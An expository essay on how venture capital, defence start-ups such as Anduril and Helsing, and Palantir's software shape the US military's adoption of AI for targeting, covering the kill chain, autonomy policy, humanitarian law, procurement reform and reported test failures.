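# Commercial incentives and the adoption of AI in military decision-making

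## How AI enters military decisions and who sells it

Military artificial intelligence is the use of AI in the systems and operations of armed forces. *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), includes logistics, cyber operations and surveillance in its definition, as well as weapons. Geairon observed in *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) that armed forces now concentrate AI in planning attacks, choosing targets and judging the results.

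Private companies supply much of this software, and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) is a keen buyer. In January 2026 it announced that it would become an "AI-first" force. By October it had more than 300 AI projects in development, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Companies and their investors profit when armed forces adopt these tools, which may also help commanders fight better. Scholars and officials disagree about how far each motive explains what armies buy, how fast they buy it and on what terms. They also disagree about how these purchases affect human control over force.

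### The targeting cycle

The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a suitable response to each, in light of the commander's objectives. A bridge or a vehicle matters as a target because of what it lets the enemy do. The US joint targeting cycle, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff teach in six phases, begins with the commander's objectives. Staff then develop and rank targets and analyse which weapons could affect them, the commander decides, a unit carries out the mission, and analysts assess the result. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* describes the quicker sequence soldiers use for a target that turns up too late for the plan. They call it the "kill chain", and its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

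In a hypothetical case, a truck-mounted rocket launcher has been shelling a port, and the commander of the defending force wants to stop it. Drones, satellites and radio receivers collect far more material than analysts could look through, so software first sorts it. One program picks out vehicles shaped like launchers, and another transcribes and translates intercepted calls. Companies already sell products for this work. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes two from American companies. Primer's tool filters, translates and summarises Russian audio. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines data from satellites, radar, ship-tracking signals and social media, and can alert users when conditions they have set are met.

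The software links six sightings to one truck, a launcher that returns after each salvo to a warehouse on the edge of a town. Analysts now have its position and can follow it. A ranking program scores the launcher against forty other candidates and puts it near the top of a list. At this point, software has proposed a target. A planning program then matches weapons to it. A large bomb would destroy the warehouse and the bakery next door, while a small missile on a drone twelve minutes away would probably destroy only the truck. A legal adviser examines the proposal and the commander approves it. By then the truck has moved thirty metres, so in the last seconds the missile's computer compares the camera image with stored pictures of the launcher and corrects the course. Afterwards, software compares images from before and after the strike.

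A mistake early in this chain affects every later step. If the first program took a crane lorry for a launcher, even accurate guidance would bring the missile to the wrong vehicle. As an example of the danger in the early steps, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that US forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe that it was carrying nuclear components to Iran.

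### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The program that ranked the launcher is a decision-support system, which is software that gathers data and proposes or ranks options, such as targets, for a person to decide on. Wood and colleagues note that such systems date from the 1970s, when they relied on hand-built decision trees. Developers now train them on data. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once it is activated.

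Under US policy, whether a guided weapon counts as autonomous depends on what a person selected. The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if its users intend it to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a given model. A missile that homes in on a launcher chosen by an operator is therefore semi-autonomous, even though a computer steers it at the end. If the commander instead sends a drone to circle over a valley for an hour and attack any launcher of that model, the drone is an autonomous weapon, even if it uses the same image-recognition software as the missile.

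Products on the market fall at several points along this range. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones sells a "last mile" module that completes an attack after jamming has cut the operator's link. In an air-combat test, the German company Helsing's Centaur software flew a Gripen fighter, with a human on board to supervise, against a second Gripen flown by a pilot.

These categories have commercial consequences. Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review, and the directive does not cover systems that are not weapons. A company that sells target-ranking software to a headquarters can therefore avoid the review, though ordinary procurement rules still apply, and its software may influence far more strikes than any one missile. The directive calls for designs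 that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* found that even a US colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements had misunderstood the earlier version on this point.

The distinction between advising and attacking holds only while a person makes a real decision. Suppose an officer sees the launcher's score, one picture and two buttons, with thirty more proposals waiting. The officer formally decides, but may have neither the time nor the independent information to disagree, in which case the arrangement differs little from an autonomous weapon with a short delay. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Another is that the software has already determined which options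 the officer will see.

War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* gives a figure of about 86 seconds per decision, based on a thousand strikes in 24 hours, the tempo that commentators widely cite for the US war with Iran in early 2026. The figure is a day divided by a thousand. Officers may have spent more time than that on each decision, because several teams can work at once and staff may have prepared many of the targets long before. Still, the figure shows how poorly a review process built for a slower war would fit this tempo.

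Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, warn that people who formally make the final decision may still be too little involved in it and not think critically enough about it. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, reject the common view that these systems are harmless aids. Wood and colleagues go further, arguing that people may be tempted to let target-recommending software choose who lives or dies, a problem they think autonomous weapons are less likely to raise.

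The time available for each decision is shrinking. One tool is meant to give US commanders new target options "within seconds", according to Tucker's *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report syndicated by NDTV, the new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas a human initiates them at present. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing current practice, so this can be true alongside the doctrine's description of future systems.

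### What the law and just war theory ask

International humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, applies to AI as it does to any other means of warfare. Three of its duties bear directly on targeting. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty of precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means and timing that spare civilians, and to call off the strike if the facts change.

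In the launcher case, the principle of distinction requires the force to determine whether the vehicle is a launcher. Under proportionality, it must weigh the expected harm to people in the bakery against the safety of the port, and as a precaution it might wait until the bakery closes. Software can help count the people, but it cannot settle what number is excessive, because that means comparing unlike things. ICRC guidance stresses that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for the decision. A lawful strike may also be unwise. In British practice, according to War on the Rocks, a legal adviser advises on whether the force could strike lawfully and a policy adviser on whether it should.

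Just war theory, the older moral tradition behind much of this law, distinguishes whether resorting to war is justified from whether those who fight it act rightly. The distinction matters for AI because a more accurate missile, for example, might improve the conduct of a war but also make leaders more willing to start one.

Meaningful human control is the principle that people should understand each use of force, be able to intervene in it, and be accountable for it. Governments disagree about what satisfies this principle.

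### The suppliers and how they earn

Prime contractors are the large established arms companies, such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing, that contract directly with a defence ministry. Typically the ministry sets the requirements and pays for much of the development, and the company then earns more from production, maintenance and upgrades, often for decades. These companies sell automation as part of the weapon. Lockheed Martin's long-range anti-ship missile, for instance, can pick a specific target out of a group of vessels.

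Software firms have a different cost structure. Palantir builds a product once and sells licences, support and updates to many customers, so each additional user costs it little and its profit grows as more of a force uses the software. It has also taken on work usually done by the prime contractors with Titan, a truck that carries hardware and software for AI targeting.

Start-ups usually spend investors' money on a product before any ministry has ordered it. Early income may come from small prototype contracts, but the investors' return depends on much larger orders later, or on the company's value rising in expectation of them. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out storage and computing power and charge by use, so they can earn money whichever targeting program an army runs. Frontier AI labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, sell access to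 those models through usage fees and government contracts. They built the models mostly for civilian customers and set their own terms of use. Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over such terms.

Contract law affects which of these companies come forward. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms, who generally found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its procurement rules. They preferred agreements that are quick, negotiable and open to repeated revision over contracts with fixed requirements. Bowne, a lawyer in the US armed forces, recommends that the Pentagon make more use of "other transactions", a legal route that allows such terms. This advice is sensible for software, which changes monthly, but it also means that the buyer adapts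 to the sellers' wishes, and fixed requirements are one way for a buyer to make sure it gets what it asked for.

### Four pressures and how to tell them apart

Of the pressures to adopt military AI, governments most readily mention rivalry between states. The revised US doctrine cites adversaries' advances as one reason American forces may need completely autonomous systems. In June 2026, President Trump ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster, partly through partnerships with industry (Edwards, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, 2026).

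Firms also compete with each other. A company whose software becomes the standard in a headquarters is hard to replace, and one that insists on restrictions may lose the contract to a competitor that doesn't. Investors press companies to grow even when they have no close competitor. Venture capital relies on a few very large successes to pay for many failures, and the political theorist Elke Schwarz argues in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* that it therefore requires exponential growth and the disruption of existing markets. She reports that venture investment in US defence start-ups doubled between 2019 and 2022.

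Military need also drives adoption. Russian jamming cuts the link between Ukrainian operators and their drones, and last-mile guidance lets a drone continue toward its target without that link.

All four pressures predict that armies will buy more AI, so a rising number of contracts is not evidence for one over another. The order of events sometimes is. Need is the more likely cause if soldiers described a problem before any company offered the product, but the sales effort probably mattered more if the product came first and an official requirement soon followed. If a force that buys from state-owned factories adopts the same tool at the same pace as one that buys from venture-backed firms, investors explain little of the adoption. A supplier that drops its restrictions just after a competitor has signed a contract is probably responding to the competitor. Contract terms can also be evidence,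 since a data format that only one company's software can read serves the seller, while faster image recognition serves soldiers as well.

Performance records would be the best evidence, because an army that buys out of need has good reason to measure whether a tool works and to drop it if it does not. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. Officials from three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, KJZZ reports, and officials from four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's own tenets for responsible AI. The office that helps to teach those tenets had filled three of its ten posts. These findings only weakly support a commercial explanation, because the sample is small, some projects were at an early stage,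 and haste ordered by political leaders would produce the same problems as pressure from sellers.

### Schwarz's thesis and the case for commercial technology

Schwarz made the broadest version of the commercial argument in Computer Weekly's *AI interview*, after attending an international summit on military AI in February 2023. She argued that war is a socio-political problem, "not an engineering problem", and that more technology makes it worse. In her view, private companies have a disproportionate say in which digital tools armies use, and they and their allies in government promote AI with an urgency that leaves no room for a proper debate. She said that presenting the technology as inevitable is "useful for some who will make money off of it". Her main example of someone promoting AI is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who for years pressed the US military to become "AI ready"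 to compete with Russia and China.

She also rejected the claim that precise weapons are humane. Drone strikes spare the attacker's soldiers, but she argued that their convenience makes states more willing to use force, so civilians may suffer more even if each strike is more precise. In terms of just war theory, she accepts that drones may improve how a war is fought but objects to their effect on the decision to resort to force. The interview cites a decade of drone warfare as evidence but gives no figures, and it is hard to know which strikes a government would have forgone without drones. The claim that precise weapons are humane could also be true even if someone profits from it.

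Bowne takes the opposing view. He argues that the Pentagon cannot get the AI it needs without commercial firms, because they fund and develop most AI and it lags far behind them in using it. He draws on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which concluded in 2021 that the United States risked falling behind its rivals. Schmidt chaired that commission, so although its conclusion may still be right, it is not independent of the industry as evidence of military need.

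The war in Ukraine is better evidence, because soldiers there find out quickly what works. Drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to the Reuters report *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, published in The Straits Times. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth attributed the spread of low-cost precise strikes to cheap computing and commercial manufacturing. That record supports the case for inexpensive drones, and probably for guidance that survives jamming, but it is much weaker support for target-ranking software in a headquarters. Faster targeting may bring a military advantage, but CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* cautions that advantage is not the same as better decisions. To show that such software meets a need, an army would have to show how often the software's proposals were right.

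## Venture capital and the defence start-ups

Schwarz's *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*, published in the journal *Finance and Society* in January 2025, offers an explanation of why venture investors would press armies harder than other sellers do. It argues that a fund that must multiply its investors' money within about ten years needs customers who buy quickly and in quantity, while defence ministries traditionally buy slowly. Schwarz argues that investors therefore set out to change how the Pentagon buys, and that this may also change how armies fight.

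### How a venture fund works

A venture capital firm raises money from pension funds, insurers, sovereign wealth funds and rich individuals, and uses it to buy shares in young companies. According to Schwarz, the managers take a yearly fee of 2–3% of the portfolio's value, plus 20–30% of the gains when the fund sells its shares. This sale, which investors call the exit, typically happens within 10 to 12 years, when the company lists on a stock exchange or a larger company buys it.

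A start-up raises money in rounds, 12 to 18 months apart. In each round, investors agree a price per share, which implies a valuation for the company, and everyone involved wants that valuation to be higher than the last one. A rise lets venture fund managers report a gain on paper long before they sell any shares, and helps them raise a larger fund next time and charge fees on it. Schwarz, drawing on work by Martin Kenney and John Zysman, concludes that a venture fund's real product is growth in valuation. A company can lose money for years and still make its early backers rich, as Uber did.

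Most start-ups fail or do only moderately well. Schwarz cites a rule of thumb that 6% of deals produce 60% of the returns. Suppose a fund makes 100 investments of $10 million each, $1 billion in all, and aims to return $3 billion. Six companies have to bring in 60% of that, or $1.8 billion, which is $300 million each and 30 times the original investment. The other 94 bring in $1.2 billion, an average of about $12.8 million each, which is not much more than the fund paid.

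Nobody knows at the start which six companies will succeed, so fund managers look for 100 that could each return 30 times the investment. A sound small company that would probably triple in value is a poor candidate, however useful its product. All 100 companies are therefore under pressure to grow very fast, including the 94 that never do.

### Why a sale to a prime contractor rarely pays enough

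Most successful start-ups end in a sale, since only about 1% reach the stock market. In defence, the natural buyers are the prime contractors. Schwarz quotes an estimate that a buyer pays "10X or 15X" for an ordinary software company but only "1X or 2X" for a defence company. She treats these multiples as returns on the investors' stake, but they may be multiples of the start-up's yearly sales, because the same source adds that stock-market investors penalise a prime contractor that pays a higher multiple than its own shares trade at.

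The fund will struggle on either reading. If its $10 million bought 15% of a company, the company must sell for $2 billion for that share to be worth $300 million. At a price of ten times sales, the company needs yearly sales of $200 million. At twice sales, it needs $1 billion, which hardly any company reaches in ten years. Lockheed Martin had sales of about $71 billion in 2024, and its market value in July 2026 was about $130 billion, according to CFi.CN's *Anduril洽谈融资估值有望达1000亿美元* (2026). A company valued at less than twice its sales will find it hard to justify buying another at ten times sales.

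If "2X" does refer to the stake, the six best companies return $20 million each and the fund earns barely more than a savings account. The table shows this calculation and the effect of delay, assuming that all the money goes in at the start and comes out at the end, with no fees.

| Outcome | Six best companies | Other 94 | Total | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target met after 10 years | $1.8 billion | $1.2 billion | $3 billion | 11.6% |
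| Six best sold at twice the stake after 10 years | $0.12 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.32 billion | 2.8% |
| Target met after 15 years | $1.8 billion | $1.2 billion | $3 billion | 7.6% |

The last row shows why slow procurement threatens the venture capital model even when the army eventually buys. Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff, who led the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, wrote that most Pentagon contracts took 18 to 24 months to finalise. A start-up that raises money every 12 to 18 months must seek new funding at least once during that wait, before the contract has brought in any revenue.

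Recent figures confirm that investors struggle to exit. Struta (2026), writing for S&P Global, found that venture funding for defence technology reached a record in 2025 while acquisitions stalled. Private equity firms, which usually buy more mature companies, have the same problem. UA.News' *Private equity investment in defense tech reaches $4bn* reports that they have made 504 deals in the defence sector since 2021 but only 101 exits.

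However, start-ups are beginning to have an alternative to being bought by a prime contractor. Schwarz noted that the largest start-ups were starting to buy others, and Banner & Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* reports that in November 2026 the drone company Shield AI agreed to pay up to $5.3 billion for Echodyne, a maker of counter-drone radars. A start-up with a high valuation can afford prices that a prime contractor can't, but such deals work only while investors still believe in the buyer's valuation.

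### Creating demand and changing the buyer

If the market does not suit the fund, the fund's managers can try to alter the market. Schwarz describes two ways of doing this.

One is to persuade the customer that it lacks something. She borrows the idea of a manufactured "value gap" from Mark Howard, who studies venture capital. In defence, she keeps finding the same few stories: Pentagon bureaucracy is the real obstacle to winning, the prime contractors' ships and jets are outdated, and a war with China may be close. The report of Schmidt's commission on AI mentions China 604 times. Anduril, the most prominent of the new arms companies, had a team whose slogan was "China 27", meaning that it would disregard any weapon that could not be ready for a war by 2027. Howard adds that, for investors, the crisis only has to stay plausible until they have sold their shares.

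This is the most speculative part of the argument. A company that sincerely expected a war in 2027 would talk and plan just as one exploiting the fear of it would. Schwarz concedes that belief and strategy are hard to tell apart, and that some of the claims may turn out to be true. Sellers benefit from the story, which is a good reason to check it but doesn't make it false.

The other way is to try to change the rules, and she has firmer evidence for this. In June 2023 a group of 13 investors and companies, including Anduril and Palantir, wrote to the defence secretary asking him to modernise the department and align capital markets with its goals. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz spent $1 million on lobbying that year. More than 50 former Pentagon officials have gone to work for venture firms. SpaceX sued the Air Force in 2014 for awarding rocket launches without competition, and dropped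 the case when the Air Force opened the bidding. Palantir won a suit against the Army in 2016, though partly because the law already required the Army to consider commercial products.

Over the same years the Pentagon changed its methods. It created separate purchasing routes for software in 2020 and used "other transactions", the flexible agreements that Bowne recommends, much more often. Schwarz points out that these agreements come with less oversight. The Pentagon also set up an Office of Strategic Capital to direct loans and guarantees to defence technology firms. In 2023 it launched Replicator, a programme to acquire thousands of cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months, a schedule short enough for a start-up between funding rounds.

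### Anduril

Palmer Luckey, who designed the Oculus virtual reality headset, founded Anduril in 2017 with several former Palantir employees. It makes drones, missiles and sensors, along with Lattice, a software platform that connects them and gives commanders a common picture. *Anduril CEO* (Albergotti, 2025) describes the company's selling point as developing products first and selling them to the military afterwards.

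Anduril's valuation has risen much as a venture investor would hope. In August 2024 the company raised $1.5 billion at a valuation of $14 billion. A round in June 2025 valued it at $30.5 billion, and in May 2026 it raised another $5 billion at $61 billion, according to CNA's *US defense firm Anduril raises $5 billion*. Jeans and Wang (2026), in *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation*, reported further talks that July. According to CFi.CN, one plan under discussion would have committed investors to a second payment at a higher valuation within a year if Anduril met financial targets. The latest valuation, about $90 billion, comes from an October 2026 offer that let employees sell up to $1.3 billion of their shares and brought the company no new money, according to Dina (2026), in *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*.

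Anduril had revenue of $2.2 billion in 2025, more than double the year before. Investors now value it at $90 billion, about 41 times that revenue. At Lockheed Martin's ratio of value to sales, Anduril would need sales of around $49 billion a year, 22 times its 2025 figure, to be worth that much. Investors may keep paying a higher multiple for a fast-growing company. Still, most of the extra sales would have to come from governments, so anyone who buys at this price has a strong interest in larger defence budgets.

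Two details fit Schwarz's model less well. Investors who bought at a $61 billion valuation can't be hoping for 30 times their stake, since that would make Anduril worth $1.8 trillion, so the hope of extreme growth applies mainly to early backers. The ten-year horizon is also less strict than it looks. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, says he is in no hurry to list the company, and employee sales and later funding rounds let some holders cash in without a listing. This eases some of the time pressure on the company, as long as the next buyer is willing to pay more.

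The contracts are large, but smaller than their headline values suggest. In March 2026 the Army signed an agreement with Anduril worth up to $20 billion over a period of up to ten years. According to Mathews (2026), it replaced more than 120 existing contracts and showed the Pentagon moving from small pilots to the kind of fixed-price deals that established contractors get. But the U.S. Army describes the $20 billion as a maximum, not a commitment. The first order came to $87.7 million, less than 0.5 per cent of that maximum, and an Anduril official called the agreement an "ordering guide", according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Says New $20 Billion Army Enterprise Deal Is An ‘Ordering Guide’*.

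In October 2026 the Army gave Anduril a further contract of up to $1.8 billion over five years for its new command-and-control system, which runs on Lattice. The base period is worth $162.8 million, according to McMiler (2026), in *Anduril Lands Up to $1.8B Army NGC2 Fielding Contract*. Lawrence (2026), in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, names I Corps as the first of the additional units to get the system. This takes it from trials in divisions to a headquarters that directs several divisions. The contract probably matters more for human control over force than any of Anduril's drones, because command-and-control software shapes what a commander sees before making a decision.

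### The test failures

In November 2025 Reuters reported that two of Anduril's Altius drones had crashed in Air Force tests in Florida. One fell 8,000 feet nose first, according to a test summary quoted in OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarises a list of problems that The Wall Street Journal published the same week. In May 2025 more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice shut themselves down because they were not following their instructions. In August a mechanical fault damaged the engine of Fury, Anduril's uncrewed fighter, before a planned flight. Ukrainian soldiers also complained that the Ghost reconnaissance drone worked poorly under Russian jamming.

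A company spokesperson told Reuters that these were "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and that failures were a natural and intentional part of testing, according to the report's text on LexisNexis. She said Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. Schimpf, speaking to Albergotti, accused established contractors of fighting dirty. When a rocket motor blew up on a test stand in June 2026, Anduril again called the failure routine, though insiders said the programme was behind schedule, according to The Next Web's *A rocket motor blew up at Anduril's Mississippi test site* (2026).

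On the whole, the company has a fair point about prototypes. Ryan reports in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* that General Atomics, an older rival building a competing uncrewed fighter, lost an aircraft in April 2026 because the autopilot had miscalculated its weight and balance. In June the Air Force chose both companies' aircraft for the next stage of development. The drone boats stopped when their software went wrong, which is much better than continuing to run.

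The reply works less well for products already in use. Ukraine had Altius drones before the Florida crashes, and Luckey had claimed they destroyed "hundreds of millions of dollars" of Russian equipment. The Defense Post contrasts that claim with interviews in which former staff, officials and drone operators described weaker performance in the field. A founder who overstates a product's record is doing what Schwarz predicts, although arms makers were exaggerating long before venture capitalists invested in them.

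The military announced an Altius contract of up to $50 million on the day of the crashes, a fact that DroneXL (2025) emphasises. The timing is weak evidence of reckless buying, because officials had presumably agreed the terms before either drone took off. The contract also covers testing and training, which a drone with problems needs.

### Helsing, and how much money there is

Europe has a similar company in Helsing, based in Munich. Its chairmen are Daniel Ek, the founder of Spotify, and Tom Enders, a former head of Airbus. Helsing raised $1.8 billion in July 2026 at a valuation of about $18 billion, up from a reported €12 billion in June 2025, according to Primary Ignition's *European Defense Startup Funding Races Toward $10.5 Billion Record in 2026* (2026). In dollars, its valuation rose roughly 30% in a year in which Anduril's doubled. Helsing says that most of its owners are still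 European, which is a selling point with governments that worry about depending on American suppliers. Yet it is financed in much the same way as Anduril, and its early investors expect much the same of it. The American venture firm General Catalyst has invested in both companies.

Totals for the whole sector are harder to establish because each data firm defines "defence technology" differently. Defense News' *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025* (2026) gives two of the totals for 2025. Garfinkle's *Defense tech VC hit a record $37.9 billion last quarter* (2026) reports the record quarter of 2026, and UA.News' *Defense tech venture investment reached $37.9 billion* adds that the quarter's total covered 269 deals.

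| Period | Total | Counted by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $49.1 billion | PitchBook, via Defense News | Venture deals, including firms with mainly civilian customers |
| 2025 | $29 billion | S&P Global, via Struta | Funding rounds of defence-focused start-ups |
| 2025 | $17.9 billion | CB Insights, via Defense News | Equity funding by its own classification, including dual-use firms |
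| 2025 | $14.5 billion | Dealroom, via Primary Ignition | Venture capital for defence start-ups in NATO countries |
| July–September 2026 | $37.9 billion | PitchBook, via UA.News | Venture deals in defence technology |
| January to about September 2026 | $27.1 billion | Dealroom, via Primary Ignition | Venture capital for defence start-ups in NATO countries |

PitchBook's figure for one quarter of 2026 is larger than Dealroom's for about nine months. PitchBook uses a wider count, which includes companies that few people would think of as arms makers. The largest exit it recorded for 2025 was a deal of about $20 billion between Nvidia and the chip firm Groq (Javaheri, 2026, *2025年第四季度国防科技风险投资趋势*).

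Totals for past years also get revised. In August 2025 PitchBook put the 2024 total at $37.9 billion (Javaheri, 2025, *2025 Vertical Snapshot*), but its later data gave $27.2 billion. Investment in 2025 was 80% higher than the later figure but only 30% higher than the earlier one. European totals vary too. Tech.eu, in *European defencetech hits record $7.4B as investment nearly triples in 2026* (2026), reports $7.4 billion by early October, while Dealroom expects $10.5 billion for the full year. All the counts show growth, but they differ too much to support a precise rate.

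Venture funding is also concentrated, as the 6% rule would suggest. Very large rounds made up more than 85% of European defence venture capital in 2026. Some investors think valuations are too high. Mina Faltas, head of the investment firm Washington Harbour Partners, called the market a bubble, and Anduril co-founder Trae Stephens said that the valuations of mid-stage defence start-ups no longer reflected reality.

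Government demand may also fall short of investors' hopes, because voters and legislators can reject the spending that investors lobby for. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, the Trump administration's plan to spend $1.5 trillion on defence in fiscal year 2027, which had begun that October, came into doubt. The congressman who expects to chair the House Armed Services Committee wants to limit the spending to $1 trillion.

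### The case for faster buying

Reformers of military procurement argue that the old system was failing soldiers and that private capital offered an alternative.

Shah and Kirchhoff argue in *Unit X* (2024) that when the military takes many years to specify, develop and approve electronics, the equipment arrives out of date and the people who use it bear the risk. Their book is about the Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon set up in 2015 to bring in commercial technology. When Shah flew an F-16 over Iraq in 2006, the aircraft's display could not show him where he was in relation to the Iranian border, so he strapped a cheap pocket computer with commercial navigation software to his leg. Anduril's executives have made a similar argument to Congress. One of them, Brose (2024), testified in *Opening Statement of Christian Brose* that the defence industrial base had failed to keep pace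 with cheap robotics and AI.

Venture funding also shifts the cost of failure from taxpayers to investors. Under a traditional development contract, taxpayers cover much of the cost even if the weapon never works. When Anduril builds a drone with its own money and nobody buys it, its investors take the loss. Schimpf (2023), in *Statement of Brian Schimpf*, asked Congress for contests between working products rather than written proposals, followed by a substantial production contract. The Air Force's uncrewed fighter programme has come close to this, with two companies, one of them a newcomer, flying real aircraft. Choosing this way is fairer and safer than judging written bids.

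Shah and Kirchhoff are not neutral, since Shah now runs a venture firm that invests in defence, and Schimpf and Brose were speaking for a seller. But many others share their complaint about slow purchasing, and even Schwarz allows that defence might benefit from more agility. ArcticToday's *Jammed and confused*, a report on a 2025 trial of American drones in Alaska, found that earlier attempts to reform the Pentagon's purchasing had yielded little progress, which is evidence against the view that investors have already remade the department.

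The claim about who bears the cost needs more qualification. Private investors do lose their stake in a failed company, but they expect to recover it from the few that succeed, and in defence the customer of a successful company is the taxpayer. The Office of Strategic Capital's loans and guarantees also move some of the risk back to the public. Lock-in can add to the public cost. Schwarz notes that people from the industry want the military to claim fewer intellectual property rights in what it buys. If an army has built its headquarters around one company's software and cannot repair or replace it alone, the supplier can raise its prices later.

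The Army has some protection against this. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes the Army's acquisition chief as saying that merging hundreds of contracts gives the service more buying power, and the Anduril agreement fixes prices and volume discounts in advance. How well this protection holds will depend on what happens at renewal, when Army units will already rely on Lattice.

If a targeting tool fails in combat, soldiers and civilians can die. Those deaths don't appear in the accounts of a fund that invested $10 million, and the most it can lose is that investment.

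### Why commercial success may not carry over to war

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at the Georgia Institute of Technology, doubts the reformers' assumption that technology which works well in business will work well for an army once the paperwork is removed. He gives his reasons in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (*Texas National Security Review*, winter 2023–24).

The argument builds on earlier work with the economist Avi Goldfarb, which describes machine learning as a cheap way of making predictions, or using available data to fill in missing information. A decision also needs judgement about which outcomes matter and how much. Automation therefore works best when the data are plentiful and resemble the cases to come, and when people can say clearly what they want.

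Lindsay argues that institutions supply these conditions in commerce. Buyers and sellers follow the same laws, record transactions in standard forms and measure success in money. An online shop sees millions of purchases a day, learns within seconds whether a customer clicked on its suggestion, and loses almost nothing if the suggestion was bad. War tends to happen where shared institutions have broken down. The enemy hides, sets out decoys and changes tactics as soon as a method starts to work against him, so older data mislead. Commanders may also disagree about their goals. The program that ranked the rocket launcher in the earlier example might never receive feedback on whether its ranking was right, because the strike destroyed the evidence or nobody went to look.

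If Lindsay is right, AI should do well in military work that resembles office work, such as ordering spare parts or scheduling flights, and badly in decisions about whom to attack. Armies that use more AI will also need more and better human judgement. The Ghost drone's trouble with Russian jamming is a small example of the problem, since the Russians were deliberately blocking a signal that the drone relied on.

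Lindsay's argument also has a commercial implication. If every theatre of war needs fresh data and constant adjustment, a software company can't keep selling the same product unchanged. It has to employ engineers for each customer and begins to resemble a consultancy, and consultancies do not return 30 times what investors put in. Its managers then have a reason to play down how much adjustment the product needs.

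Commerce and war overlap more than this argument suggests. Shooting down small drones has some of the features Lindsay finds in business: the target is easy to define, attacks come often, and the crew learns at once whether it hit. This may help explain why the first order under Anduril's large Army agreement was for counter-drone software. Armies can also build up the data they lack, as Ukraine has done with its footage from the front, and general-purpose models now need far less data for each new task than the systems of 2023 did. But a commander still can't use these models to settle how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify, so the argument about judgement has held up better than the one about data.

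### From purchasing to the battlefield

Schwarz's claims about procurement and her claims about war need separate treatment, because the evidence for them is so different in quality.

The evidence on procurement is good. Investors and start-ups publicly asked for faster and more flexible buying, hired former officials and went to court, and the Pentagon then moved a long way in the direction they wanted. It is less certain how much of this change they caused. The Pentagon founded the Defense Innovation Unit in 2015, before most of the investment arrived, so the Pentagon was at first the one seeking out companies. Russia's invasion of Ukraine would have increased demand for cheap drones whoever financed them. One can say with confidence only that venture investors pressed for a change that officials were already making, and that they influenced how far it went and which companies benefited.

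Her conclusions about combat are mostly inferences, and she words them as such. She suggests that faith in flawless information may make global surveillance seem normal, that hasty adoption is likely to bring faulty products into use and harm civilians, and that a sector which needs extreme growth has something to gain from war. Each of these is plausible, but for an investor's deadline to lead to a civilian's death, the company has to cut its testing short, the army has to miss the fault, an officer has to trust the output, and the resulting strike has to be one that a better tool would have prevented.

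Anduril's record supports only the beginning of that chain: bold claims, immature products and a customer willing to keep ordering. In the reported failures, machines crashed, stalled or lost their way, and none of the reports describes a weapon that attacked the wrong target. Crashes are also easier to notice than errors in ranking software, which could go on for months before anyone compared the list with what was on the ground.

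## Project Maven and Palantir's targeting software

Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, the main American software for finding and ranking targets. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to label drone footage with AI. The project's history helps to separate military need from commercial pressure, because soldiers faced this problem before any company had a product to solve it, and the largest sums came much later.

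### From drone video to artillery

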